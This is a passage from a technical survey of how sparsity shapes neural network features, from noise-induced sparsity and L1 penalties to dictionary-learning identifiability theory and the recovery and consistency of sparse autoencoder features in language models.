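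When the number of active units is tightly limited, features that occur together can cause polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses TopK sparse autoencoders and shows that polysemantic units can lower the reconstruction error by capturing combinations of features that monosemantic units can't within the limit.

Suppose an autoencoder has two units, only one of which can be active at a time. Features A and B occur together in 20% of inputs, and B occurs alone in 10%. With one unit for each feature, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.2. If the second unit instead represents A and B in equal parts, it reconstructs the combination exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 when B occurs alone, for an average of 0.05. This unit is polysemantic because of the data and the limit on activity, so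 better optimisation would not make it monosemantic.

### Sparse activity from noise

A negative bias can make a ReLU neuron's activity sparse without a penalty, because it keeps the neuron at zero unless its input is strong enough. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared negative biases with L1 penalties on the activations. Strong penalties hurt task performance, while weak ones left more polysemantic neurons. A network initialised with negative biases and trained without a penalty was about as monosemantic as the best L1 network and reached a lower loss.

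Training on noisy data can produce negative biases by itself. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained ReLU autoencoders to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 images from copies with random noise. Noise in the input also disturbs the sum that a neuron computes before its ReLU. If that disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change in the neuron's output is 0.96 when the sum without noise is 2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.006 when it is −2. A neuron that isn't needed for an image therefore adds the least noise when its sum is well below zero.

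Larger weights don't protect a neuron from noise, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Bricken and colleagues derived two other effects from the loss. It pushes the activations of active neurons well above zero, so that noise rarely switches them off, and it pushes different neurons to respond to different patterns, so that the same noise doesn't disturb them at the same time.

As the noise increased, fewer of the layer's 10,000 neurons were active for each image. The neurons' biases converged to nearly the same negative value, and a single bias shared by all neurons worked almost as well as separate ones. This shared bias plays the role of λ in the soft threshold. The networks stayed sparse after the noise was removed.

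With enough noise, many neurons responded to edges at particular places and angles, like cells in the visual cortex. Others responded to a small spot that contrasted with its surroundings, like cells in the retina. L1 training with weights of fixed length also produced edge detectors, but no spot detectors. Bricken and colleagues suggested that noise might reduce polysemanticity too. However, Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons, rather than the input, can cause incidental polysemanticity.

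The effect of noise on accuracy varied between models. In a small language model, adding noise early in training reduced the share of active neurons in the three blocks from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and 14% respectively, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the image classifier AlexNet, adding noise early in training lowered accuracy on new images by about 20 percentage points. Noise doesn't always lead to sparsity. On a simplified version of the images, plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches found a solution with about half the neurons active.

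### Neurons left dead by the penalty

An L1 penalty can leave many neurons permanently inactive. In the tied autoencoder, a neuron that represents no feature has all its weights at zero, where its gradient is also zero, so it stays inactive. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, only 252 neurons remain in use, four of which represent two features each. The penalty therefore produces both activation sparsity (one active neuron per input) and neuron sparsity (about 94% of the layer unused).

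Bricken and colleagues' single-layer networks became sparse under noise without any dead neurons, whereas L1 killed most of the neurons in their experiments. They saw this as an advantage of noise. But in one run with noise and the Adam optimiser, about 92% of neurons died after both the loss and the average number of active neurons had levelled off. They suspected that Adam keeps updating inactive neurons using outdated averages of their gradients. Larger batches reduced the number of deaths. When they compared noise, L1 and TopK on image pixels, sparser networks had more dead neurons with all three methods.

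Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, compared L1 and TopK in a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units, attached to a network trained on computer-generated images. TopK, which reduced the number of active units from 500 to 50, left 34% of units dead on simple black-and-white shapes and 63% on coloured scenes. L1 left 42% and 91% dead, respectively. They regard this as a collapse of interpretability intrinsic to sparsification. But only five or six properties varied between the images, and the two methods had almost the same reconstruction error, so many of the dead units may have been unnecessary.

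Dead neurons don't account for all the sparsity that L1 produces. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a mild penalty made over 99% of feed-forward activations zero with little effect on performance. During training, some tokens often had orders of magnitude more non-zero activations than the average token, which means many of the neurons inactive for a typical token were not dead.

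## Sparse features in networks trained on tasks

Unlike an autoencoder, a network that predicts a label or the next word does not need to preserve its whole input, so sparsity can help it ignore irrelevant information. Sparsity can also slow training or worsen the network's predictions, depending on what is sparse and what the task requires.

### Local connections from an L1 penalty

Convolutional networks suit images because each neuron takes input from only a small patch (local connectivity) and neurons at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing). In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) asked whether a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from every pixel, could learn this structure from data.

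As controls, Neyshabur trained three networks that differed only in their first layer, which was either convolutional with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, locally connected with the same patches but no weight sharing, or fully connected. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), local connectivity accounted for 7.2 points of the 8.4 percentage-point gap between the fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

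Neyshabur then trained the fully connected network with a method called β-LASSO. Each update to a weight θ has two steps:

θ ← θ − η(g + λ sign(θ)), then θ ← 0 if |θ| < βλ,

where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. The first step is gradient descent with an L1 penalty, and the second removes small weights without shrinking the others. With β = 50 and λ = 0.00001, the cutoff is 0.0005. A weight at zero can return only if a single step carries it past the cutoff, which takes a gradient of at least 0.005 at the initial learning rate of 0.1. As the learning rate falls, the required gradient grows, so zeros become harder to reverse.

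The table gives the accuracy on new images, in per cent. CIFAR-100 contains photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| First layer and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO with β = 0 | 82.45 | 55.58 | 93.80 |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO with β = 50 | 85.19 | 59.56 | 94.07 |
| Locally connected, SGD | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
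| Convolutional, SGD | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |

With β = 0 there is no cutoff, so the L1 pull alone produced more than half of the improvement on CIFAR-10.

Neyshabur counted the non-zero weights and looked at pictures of them to find out whether the connections had become local. The fully connected first layer starts with about 118 million weights and the locally connected one with about 9 million, but after β-LASSO the fully connected layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected one. The count measures only sparsity, and Neyshabur did not calculate a score for locality, so the evidence for locality comes from pictures of a random sample of neurons with at least 20 non-zero weights. These weights clustered in small neighbourhoods but often skipped adjacent pixels, which carry nearly the same information. Under SGD, the weights covered the whole image, although neighbouring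 weights had similar values.

The L1 penalty treats all pixels alike, so the locality must have come from the data. But the training data included distorted copies of the images, and distortions such as shifts depend on which pixels are neighbours. Neyshabur also got better results with a stronger penalty on the first layer, a choice that draws on knowledge of where convolutions help.

β-LASSO did not attempt to learn weight sharing. Neyshabur proved a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the number of non-zero weights but only logarithmically with the size of the original network. According to the bound, sharing weights helps further only if the pattern of sharing has a short description, so merely pushing weights towards equal values would not be enough.

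### Less training signal for each weight

Zero activations can make a network harder to train. In *How Far Can We Go Without Convolution*, Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) trained fully connected ReLU networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the share of zero activations increased with depth. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increased this share further.

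A ReLU neuron passes back no gradient while its output is zero. If it is inactive for 80% of the examples, its incoming weights learn from only the other 20%. The update to a weight is also proportional to the activation of the neuron that feeds it. If that neuron is also inactive for 80% of the examples, independently of the first, the weight learns from only 4%. Convolutional networks offset this by using each weight at many positions in every image.

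As a remedy, Lin and colleagues proposed inserting narrow linear layers between the wide ReLU layers, for example 1,000 linear neurons between two layers of 4,000 ReLU neurons. A linear neuron always passes back a gradient and is almost never exactly zero. Each weight then needs only one active ReLU neuron to be updated, so in the example it learns from 20% of the data instead of 4%.

The weight matrices on either side of the linear layer multiply to give a single matrix of rank at most 1,000, so the linear layer adds no expressive power. It halves the number of weights between the ReLU layers, from 16 million to 8 million. This bottleneck limits both width and dimension.

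The network with the linear layer reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than any of the pure ReLU networks in the comparison. Lin and colleagues raised this to 65.8% by first training the layers one at a time as autoencoders whose hidden units had no biases. A deeper version with dropout reached 69.6%, and adding distorted copies of the training images raised the best result to 78.6%. Layer-by-layer training left most neurons dead in the higher layers of the pure ReLU networks, but none in the second ReLU layer of the network with a bottleneck.

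These results do not show that the training signal is the cause, because the linear layer also reduces the rank and the number of weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each neuron, improved accuracy by about as much.

Large language models train on so much data that even neurons that are rarely active can learn from many tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, each feed-forward layer has 5,632 neurons. The L1 penalty reduced the average number active for each token from 911 to 29, with little effect on performance. An average neuron in the sparse model is active for only 0.5% of tokens, but each training step uses about a million tokens, so it still learns from about 5,400 of them.

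This average does not show that more than 30% of neurons received no signal and were inactive for every token in a training step. Repeatedly adding noise to these neurons' incoming weights revived almost all of them. This brought little clear benefit, as average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 46.2% to 46.6% and the prediction loss did not improve.

Sparsity also doesn't always increase with depth. In the same model, the first two layers had the fewest active neurons, and activity peaked around the sixth of 28 layers, compared with around the thirteenth without the penalty. Many current language models use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, but *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes effective sparsity in these models even without a penalty.

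### Softmax linear units

Researchers have also used sparse activity to make neurons easier to interpret. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in language models with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Because of the fraction, a large value in one neuron reduces the outputs of the others. For example, a feature on a single neuron passes almost unchanged, from (4, 0, 0, 0) to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same length spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

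Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations and rescales them to a standard size, made the models perform like ordinary ones within 5% of their size.

To measure interpretability, evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading the passages that activated it most strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The evaluators belonged to the research team but did not know which model each neuron came from.

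In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU and layer normalisation raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary model. With 60 neurons from each model, the difference is about five neurons and could be due to chance. In a 16-layer model, layer normalisation alone produced about half of the gain.

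Layer normalisation may also have let other features stay hidden. If SoLU shrinks all the activations because a feature is spread over many neurons, layer normalisation enlarges them again, so later layers can still use the feature. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after layer normalisation than before it. The researcher did not sort the examples blind, so this is weaker evidence than the blinded test.

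The blinded test would have missed such features because it used only the strongest activations. The team later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. SoLU gave more neurons a recognisable main feature, but the test could not show whether those neurons were monosemantic.

### Several features on one active neuron

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained language models that could activate only one neuron at a time. This restriction rules out superposition, but they still found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features. They attributed this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

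One example has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Under squared error, the two options would tie at 0.5.

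Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. But their example, in which a model must distinguish A, B, C and D, assumes that neurons are scarce. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C and identify D when none of them is active, reducing the loss to zero.

Newer models combine sparse activity with much wider layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies TopK to the feed-forward layers of a language model and finds that a moderate increase in width can offset the performance lost to extreme sparsity. Its main model, with k = 8, scored 0.866 on an automated test of neuron interpretability. The model can still contain polysemantic neurons despite this high average score, and one of the paper's case studies traces how compression produces them.

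Wide layers take a lot of compute to train, so some designs use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small networks. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) makes the router favour the experts with the sparsest activity. The resulting model predicted text better than GPT-2 and was more interpretable than sparse autoencoders, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is a weak baseline for predictive performance.

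In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) reduced each expert to one linear neuron. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters. For the same computation, these models predicted text about as well as or better than models with larger experts or ordinary dense layers. Giving the neurons a non-linear activation function made the predictions worse, probably because selecting neurons already makes the layer non-linear.

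For each token, each of the layer's parallel channels applies a linear map of rank at most 8. Tokens therefore pass through narrow linear bottlenecks, as in the networks of Lin and colleagues, but different tokens can use different bottlenecks. Schug found that a small model trained on children's stories often selected similar neurons for tokens with related meanings. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, but "wore" had no close match.

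Ordinary language models can also rely on few neurons for a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they replaced the activations of all but about 200 neurons with their averages, the model's preference for the correct form barely changed.

A circuit built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units as one built from neurons. Measuring the layer's outputs, where the next weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together, required about 100 times as many units as measuring the neurons directly. Some of the apparent disadvantage of neurons therefore came from earlier studies measuring these outputs instead. The result doesn't show that the 200 neurons are monosemantic, because they may do other things in other kinds of text.

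### When a smooth target needs many neurons

Sparse features can also make a network generalise worse. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, compared two ways of training a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer.

In feature training, the neurons' input weights change substantially. With slight weight decay or very small initial weights, the neurons gather in a limited number of directions, and this number is roughly proportional to the number of training examples. In fixed-feature training, also called lazy training, the initial weights are so large that the network can fit the data while barely changing them, using a continuous spread of nearly fixed neurons.

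A few ReLU neurons can't reproduce a smooth function exactly, because each one adds a kink. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle and the correct output is the same everywhere on it. Four equally weighted neurons without biases, pointing right, up, left and down, give an output that is 41% higher on the diagonals than on the axes. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the difference is 8%, and only a continuous spread of neurons removes it. A sparse network can therefore be wrong between training points even if it fits all of them.

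Petrini and colleagues calculated how quickly the error falls with the number of training examples, n, for random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. The squared error is proportional to n^(−β), where

β = min(2d, 2s)/(d − 1) for fixed features,
β = min(d + 2, 2s)/(d − 1) for learned features,

and s measures the smoothness of the target. For a very smooth target in five dimensions, β is 2.5 with fixed features and 1.75 with learned ones. Ten times as much data then divides the error by about 316 and 56, respectively. For a rougher target with s = 2, both exponents are 1, so sparsity brings no disadvantage in the rate.

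The formulas rest partly on heuristic arguments, but simulations supported them. For very smooth targets, the exponents approach 2 and 1 as the number of dimensions grows, so the disadvantage of learned features persists.

In the same comparison on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, fully connected networks with fixed features again had lower error. Petrini and colleagues suggest that this is because slightly deforming an image rarely changes its class, so the correct function varies smoothly under such deformations. To test this, they moved each pixel by about one position on average and compared the change in the network's output with the change caused by random noise of equal size. Relative to noise, deformations affected the networks with fixed features less than the others on all three datasets. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish that the other networks'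 greater sensitivity to deformations caused their higher error.

Learned features have the advantage when the target depends on only a few directions in the input, because neurons can learn to respond only to those directions. Ng's experiment with a single relevant variable was an extreme case.

Neyshabur's experiment on CIFAR-10 involved a different kind of sparsity, so its result need not contradict this one. β-LASSO removes connections to irrelevant pixels and can still leave many neurons that take input from different patches. Feature training reduces the number of distinct neurons, which makes it harder for the network to respond smoothly to deformations. Neyshabur also trained on distorted images and did not compare β-LASSO with fixed features.

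Sparsity therefore helps when the task depends on few features and the architecture can express them with few units. A fully connected network may need only a few weights to detect an edge, but it needs many neurons to be insensitive to every small deformation. Convolution and pooling can build in some of that insensitivity, but they don't fully explain the success of modern image networks. Many of the best ones start out sensitive to deformations and become less so as they learn features.

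## When a sparse dictionary recovers the parts that made the data

Sparse features can help a network with its task without matching the separate causes that produced its data. Research on dictionary learning examines when the two coincide. It treats each data point x as a weighted sum of a few directions. The directions are the columns, or elements, of a dictionary D, and the weights form a sparse code z, so that x ≈ Dz. Both D and z are unknown. With an L1 penalty, the task is to minimise

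Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁)

over the dictionary and all the codes, while keeping every column of D at length 1. An L1 sparse autoencoder has the same objective, but an encoder computes its codes.

### Why principal components mix the causes

PCA's directions must be perpendicular, and all of them can be active for every data point. Suppose half the data points are random multiples of (1, 0) and the other half are random multiples of (0.6, 0.8), with the same variance. PCA returns (0.89, 0.45), which lies midway between the two original directions, and the perpendicular direction (0.45, −0.89). Each data point then has two non-zero weights. A preference for sparsity favours a dictionary made of the two original directions, because each point then has only one non-zero weight.

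If the causes were perpendicular and equally strong, the data would vary equally in every direction, so PCA could not distinguish the causes from any other pair of perpendicular axes.

PCA depends only on variances and pairwise correlations, so it can miss local structure such as edges. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that the principal components of small patches of photographs spread over the whole patch instead of picking out local structure. Noise with the same mix of frequencies as the photographs, but no edges, gave components that looked identical.

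### Filters from natural images

Olshausen and Field instead minimised

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ S(zⱼ/σ),

where x holds the pixels of a patch, σ sets the scale of the weights and S(u) = log(1 + u²). This penalty is lower when a few weights carry the activity than when many share it. Using |u| in place of log(1 + u²) gave similar results.

Training alternated between two steps. In the inference step, the dictionary stayed fixed while an optimiser searched for the best code for each patch. In the learning step, after every 100 patches, each column of D moved in the direction of the average of zⱼ(x − Dz), the reconstruction error weighted by the column's activity. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the columns' lengths to keep the variance of every weight zⱼ equal. This prevented the model from reducing the sparsity penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the columns to compensate, a problem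 that sparse autoencoders share.

One sparse dictionary had 192 columns, trained on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most columns had become small filters for edges at a particular place, angle and scale. These filters resembled the preferred patterns of simple cells in the primary visual cortex but were less elongated, at about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells.

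The objective contains no information about edges or which pixels are neighbours, so this structure must have come from the photographs. The sparsity of the codes is weaker evidence of structure in the photographs, because the inference step pushes small weights down and so produced activity with a sharp peak near zero even with a random dictionary. Training raised the kurtosis, a measure of how peaked the activity is, from 7 to 20.

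The true causes of a photograph are unknown, so the learned filters can't be checked against them. Olshausen and Field therefore also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known parts, including single pixels, gratings and overlapping edge-like patterns that were not orthogonal. Starting from a random dictionary, the algorithm recovered the parts in each case. Their 1997 follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries with more columns than the data has dimensions.

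Many algorithms have since found similar filters in different collections of images. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) take this as a sign that the filters may be canonical. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, they ask when the data allow only one sparse dictionary.

### One code for a known dictionary

Suppose first that the dictionary D is known. Its spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when multiplied by some set of non-zero weights. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3 if no two lie on the same line.

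If spark(D) is greater than 2k, no data point has two different codes with at most k non-zero entries each. Suppose z and z′ were two such codes, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns of D is linearly dependent. This contradicts spark(D) > 2k. The condition is also necessary. If 2k or fewer columns add up to zero with non-zero weights, splitting the terms between the two sides of the equation, with at most k on each side, gives two different codes for the same point.

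Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition requires n to be at least 2k. According to Garfinkle and Hillar, almost every dictionary with n ≥ 2k satisfies it. A randomly chosen dictionary for a layer with 768 dimensions would therefore give unique codes with up to 384 active elements, however many columns it had.

This guarantee says nothing about noise, because two different codes could produce almost the same data point. The restricted isometry property rules that out by requiring

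(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Applied to the difference between two codes, it keeps their data points apart. Neither condition is practical to verify for a large dictionary. Computing the spark is NP-hard. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 4,096 columns and 40 active at a time, which allows about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations.

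### When the dictionary is also unknown

Data can never determine an unknown dictionary uniquely. Swapping two columns and the matching entries of every code leaves the data unchanged, as does doubling a column and halving the matching entries. If the entries can be negative, the sign of each column is arbitrary too.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that if D satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough varied examples of every combination of k elements, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with k-sparse codes must equal D up to the order and scale of its elements.

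With k = 2, the idea behind the proof is that data points using elements 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those using elements 1 and 3 fill another. With enough points on each plane, any competing dictionary has to reproduce both planes. The planes meet only along the direction of element 1, so the competing dictionary has to contain that direction.

For a given dictionary of m elements, the theorem needs at most k + 1 random examples of each combination of k elements. That is 646,800 examples when m = 100 and k = 3, and about 10⁹⁸ when m = 4,096 and k = 40. Fewer may be enough, but no real dataset for a large autoencoder could meet the theorem's condition.

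Garfinkle and Hillar's proof requires far fewer combinations. Each element must be the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. For example, 100 elements can be arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, with each row and each column as one combination. Each element is then the only one that its row and column share, so 20 combinations are enough, out of 1.7 × 10¹³ possible combinations of 10 elements. The proof still requires a huge number of examples of each combination.

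Their theorem also covers noisy data, where the errors in the recovered columns are at most proportional to the noise. It also applies when the dictionary's size is guessed wrong. If someone fits 110 elements to data from the grid, at least 90 of the 100 true ones must be among them. But the elements must occur in some variety of combinations, because if two always occur together, many other pairs of directions in their plane would fit the data just as well.

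Hillar and Sommer describe a test of this theory on real images. The test used random projection to compress patches of 16 × 16 pixels to half as many numbers. A dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked random. But correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge filters, so the compression had preserved the codes, as the theory predicts.

These theorems describe a successful solution but do not show how to find one. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) presented what its authors believed to be the first efficient dictionary learning algorithm with provable guarantees.

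### What a single encoder pass can miss

Olshausen and Field ran a separate optimisation for every image patch, which would be slow for the billions of activations used to train large sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one function, typically f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), and applies it to every input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes this as amortised inference. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible codes is called the amortisation gap.

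Sparse codes can be unique with non-negative weights even when they are not unique with signed weights, as three dictionary directions in a plane show. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. Their spark is 3, so codes with one active element are unique. Codes with two active elements are not unique if weights can be negative, because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. Requiring non-negative weights makes them unique, because any two exact codes for a point differ by the same amount in all three weights, so exactly one non-negative code contains a zero.

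No encoder of the form ReLU(Wx + b) can find all these codes. Its first unit would have to output 1 for d₁ and 2 for 2d₁, so its bias must be zero and its weights w must satisfy w·d₁ = 1. It would also have to output 1 for both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, which requires w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. But d₁ = −(d₂ + d₃), so w·d₁ would have to be 0, which contradicts w·d₁ = 1.

The table shows results for W = Dᵀ and b = 0. The last column gives the result of applying the step z ← ReLU(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)) five times from z = 0, so each pass encodes the part of x that the previous passes did not reconstruct.

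| Input | True code | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.97, 0.97, 0) |
| 3d₁ + d₂ | (3, 1, 0) | (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.97, 0.94, 0) |

For 3d₁ + d₂, a single pass misses the second element entirely, because the strong first element pushes its input below zero.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved in general that a single linear map followed by ReLU gets some codes wrong whenever there are more elements than dimensions and at least two elements can be active at once. If the map handled every single element and every pair correctly, no unit could respond to another unit's element. That would require as many independent directions as there are elements, but the data have fewer.

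The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so it is consistent with earlier proofs that a similar encoder recovers most codes drawn from suitable random distributions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap also depends on training, since an encoder capable of finding the best codes may not learn to find them.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 elements in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, the correlation with those codes was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units than for the standard encoder. When neither the true codes nor the dictionary was known, optimising each code separately raised the correlation by more than 10%.

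The results on GPT-2 activations were less clear. In an automated test of how well a language model could explain the features, the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, while the standard encoder and separate optimisation both scored about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the separate optimisation well. The true codes for GPT-2 are unknown, so this test measured interpretability rather than recovery.

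### Recovery guarantees for sparse autoencoders

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified version of their training procedure can find the true features. The full procedure adjusts each unit's bias until the unit is active at a chosen rate. In the simplified version, the biases are fixed and the units learn independently. The proof assumes that each data point combines a small number of features with non-negative strengths, that the features have random directions and similar frequencies, and that the autoencoder has at least roughly n^1.5 units for n features. With high probability, each feature then has a unit that aligns with it almost exactly after a fixed number of steps.

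The features must also seldom occur together. With n features, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached 1/16. With 65,536 features, the threshold would be 1/256, or about 0.4%, so a feature that occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, would exceed it.

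Researchers can't check this condition on a real network without knowing its features, but it looks doubtful. When Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 66,000 units on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, several units were active for more than 10% of tokens. The full method, which sets different target rates for different groups of units, reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and found features that were more consistent across runs. L1 training found even more consistent features in three of four comparisons, although the theorem does not cover L1 training.

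A real autoencoder may also have too few units for all the features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each representation is an exact sum of K features from a well-behaved dictionary and that no feature always accompanies another. They prove that if an autoencoder with m units uses the correct K and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common.

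This guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only about √m features for an autoencoder with m units, even when the constant is 1. With 131,072 units, that is about 362 features. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share than the guarantee covers.

Since nobody knows the true features or the lowest possible error, Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 units had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 units. Between autoencoders trained on different texts, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The matches fit the theory but don't establish it, because autoencoders with the same objective could share directions for other reasons. Peng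 and colleagues leave tests on the internal activations of language models to future work.

### Agreement between training runs

Nelson and colleagues ask whether two training runs find the same dictionary and codes, not whether either run finds the true features. Their theorem requires the restricted isometry property to hold only for combinations of dictionary elements that actually occur, and those combinations must be varied enough. Under these conditions, the differences between runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

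Researchers can estimate this version of the property on a trained autoencoder by measuring how far its jointly active columns are from perpendicular. But the estimate is an average over selected combinations of columns, while the theorem depends on the worst case. The reconstruction error on real activations was also far from zero, between 0.15 and 0.24 for inputs of length 1.

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to TopK, adding them one at a time. They allowed negative weights, penalised overlap between jointly active columns, and replaced the encoder with one that makes five passes, much like the one in the last column of the table above. They used artificial data with 4,096 elements in 768 dimensions, the small language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. The table shows how closely the sets of active units agreed between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

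| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative weights | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With five passes added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The first repair had an advantage on the artificial data, because the true weights took both signs and ordinary TopK would need two units for each element. There was also a clear amortisation gap. With the dictionaries from the second row, running a separate optimisation for each input raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.91.

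On Pythia, the same optimisation lowered agreement from 0.63 to 0.40, so a weak encoder was not the main cause of the differences between runs. The five-pass encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both real models but also the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulty training it.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to remove the freedom to reorder dictionary elements. Their autoencoder must reconstruct its input from the first unit alone, then from the first two, and so on, so training tends to put common features first. They proved that the best solution recovers the true dictionary in order of frequency if the spark condition holds and the weights are non-negative. Their proof assumes that the data determine the dictionary, but they don't state how varied the data must be.

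On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the method ordered features more consistently between runs than an earlier method that orders only a few groups of units. The features themselves matched better among roughly the first thousand units but worse overall.

Wang and colleagues also used artificial data with 100 known elements, which let them compare agreement between runs with recovery of the true dictionary. For ordinary TopK, the average cosine similarity between matched elements was 0.57 between two runs and 0.48 between a run and the true dictionary. For the ordered autoencoder, it was 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the true dictionary. Agreement between runs can therefore overstate or understate recovery.

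## What sparse autoencoders find in language models and what their objective imposes

Since nobody has a true dictionary for a language model, researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people can interpret its units, how well it reconstructs the model's activations, and how the model's output changes when someone alters a unit. An autoencoder can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

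### Training on a finished model

Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record one layer's activations for every token, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct them. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the autoencoder never receives the text or the model's predictions.

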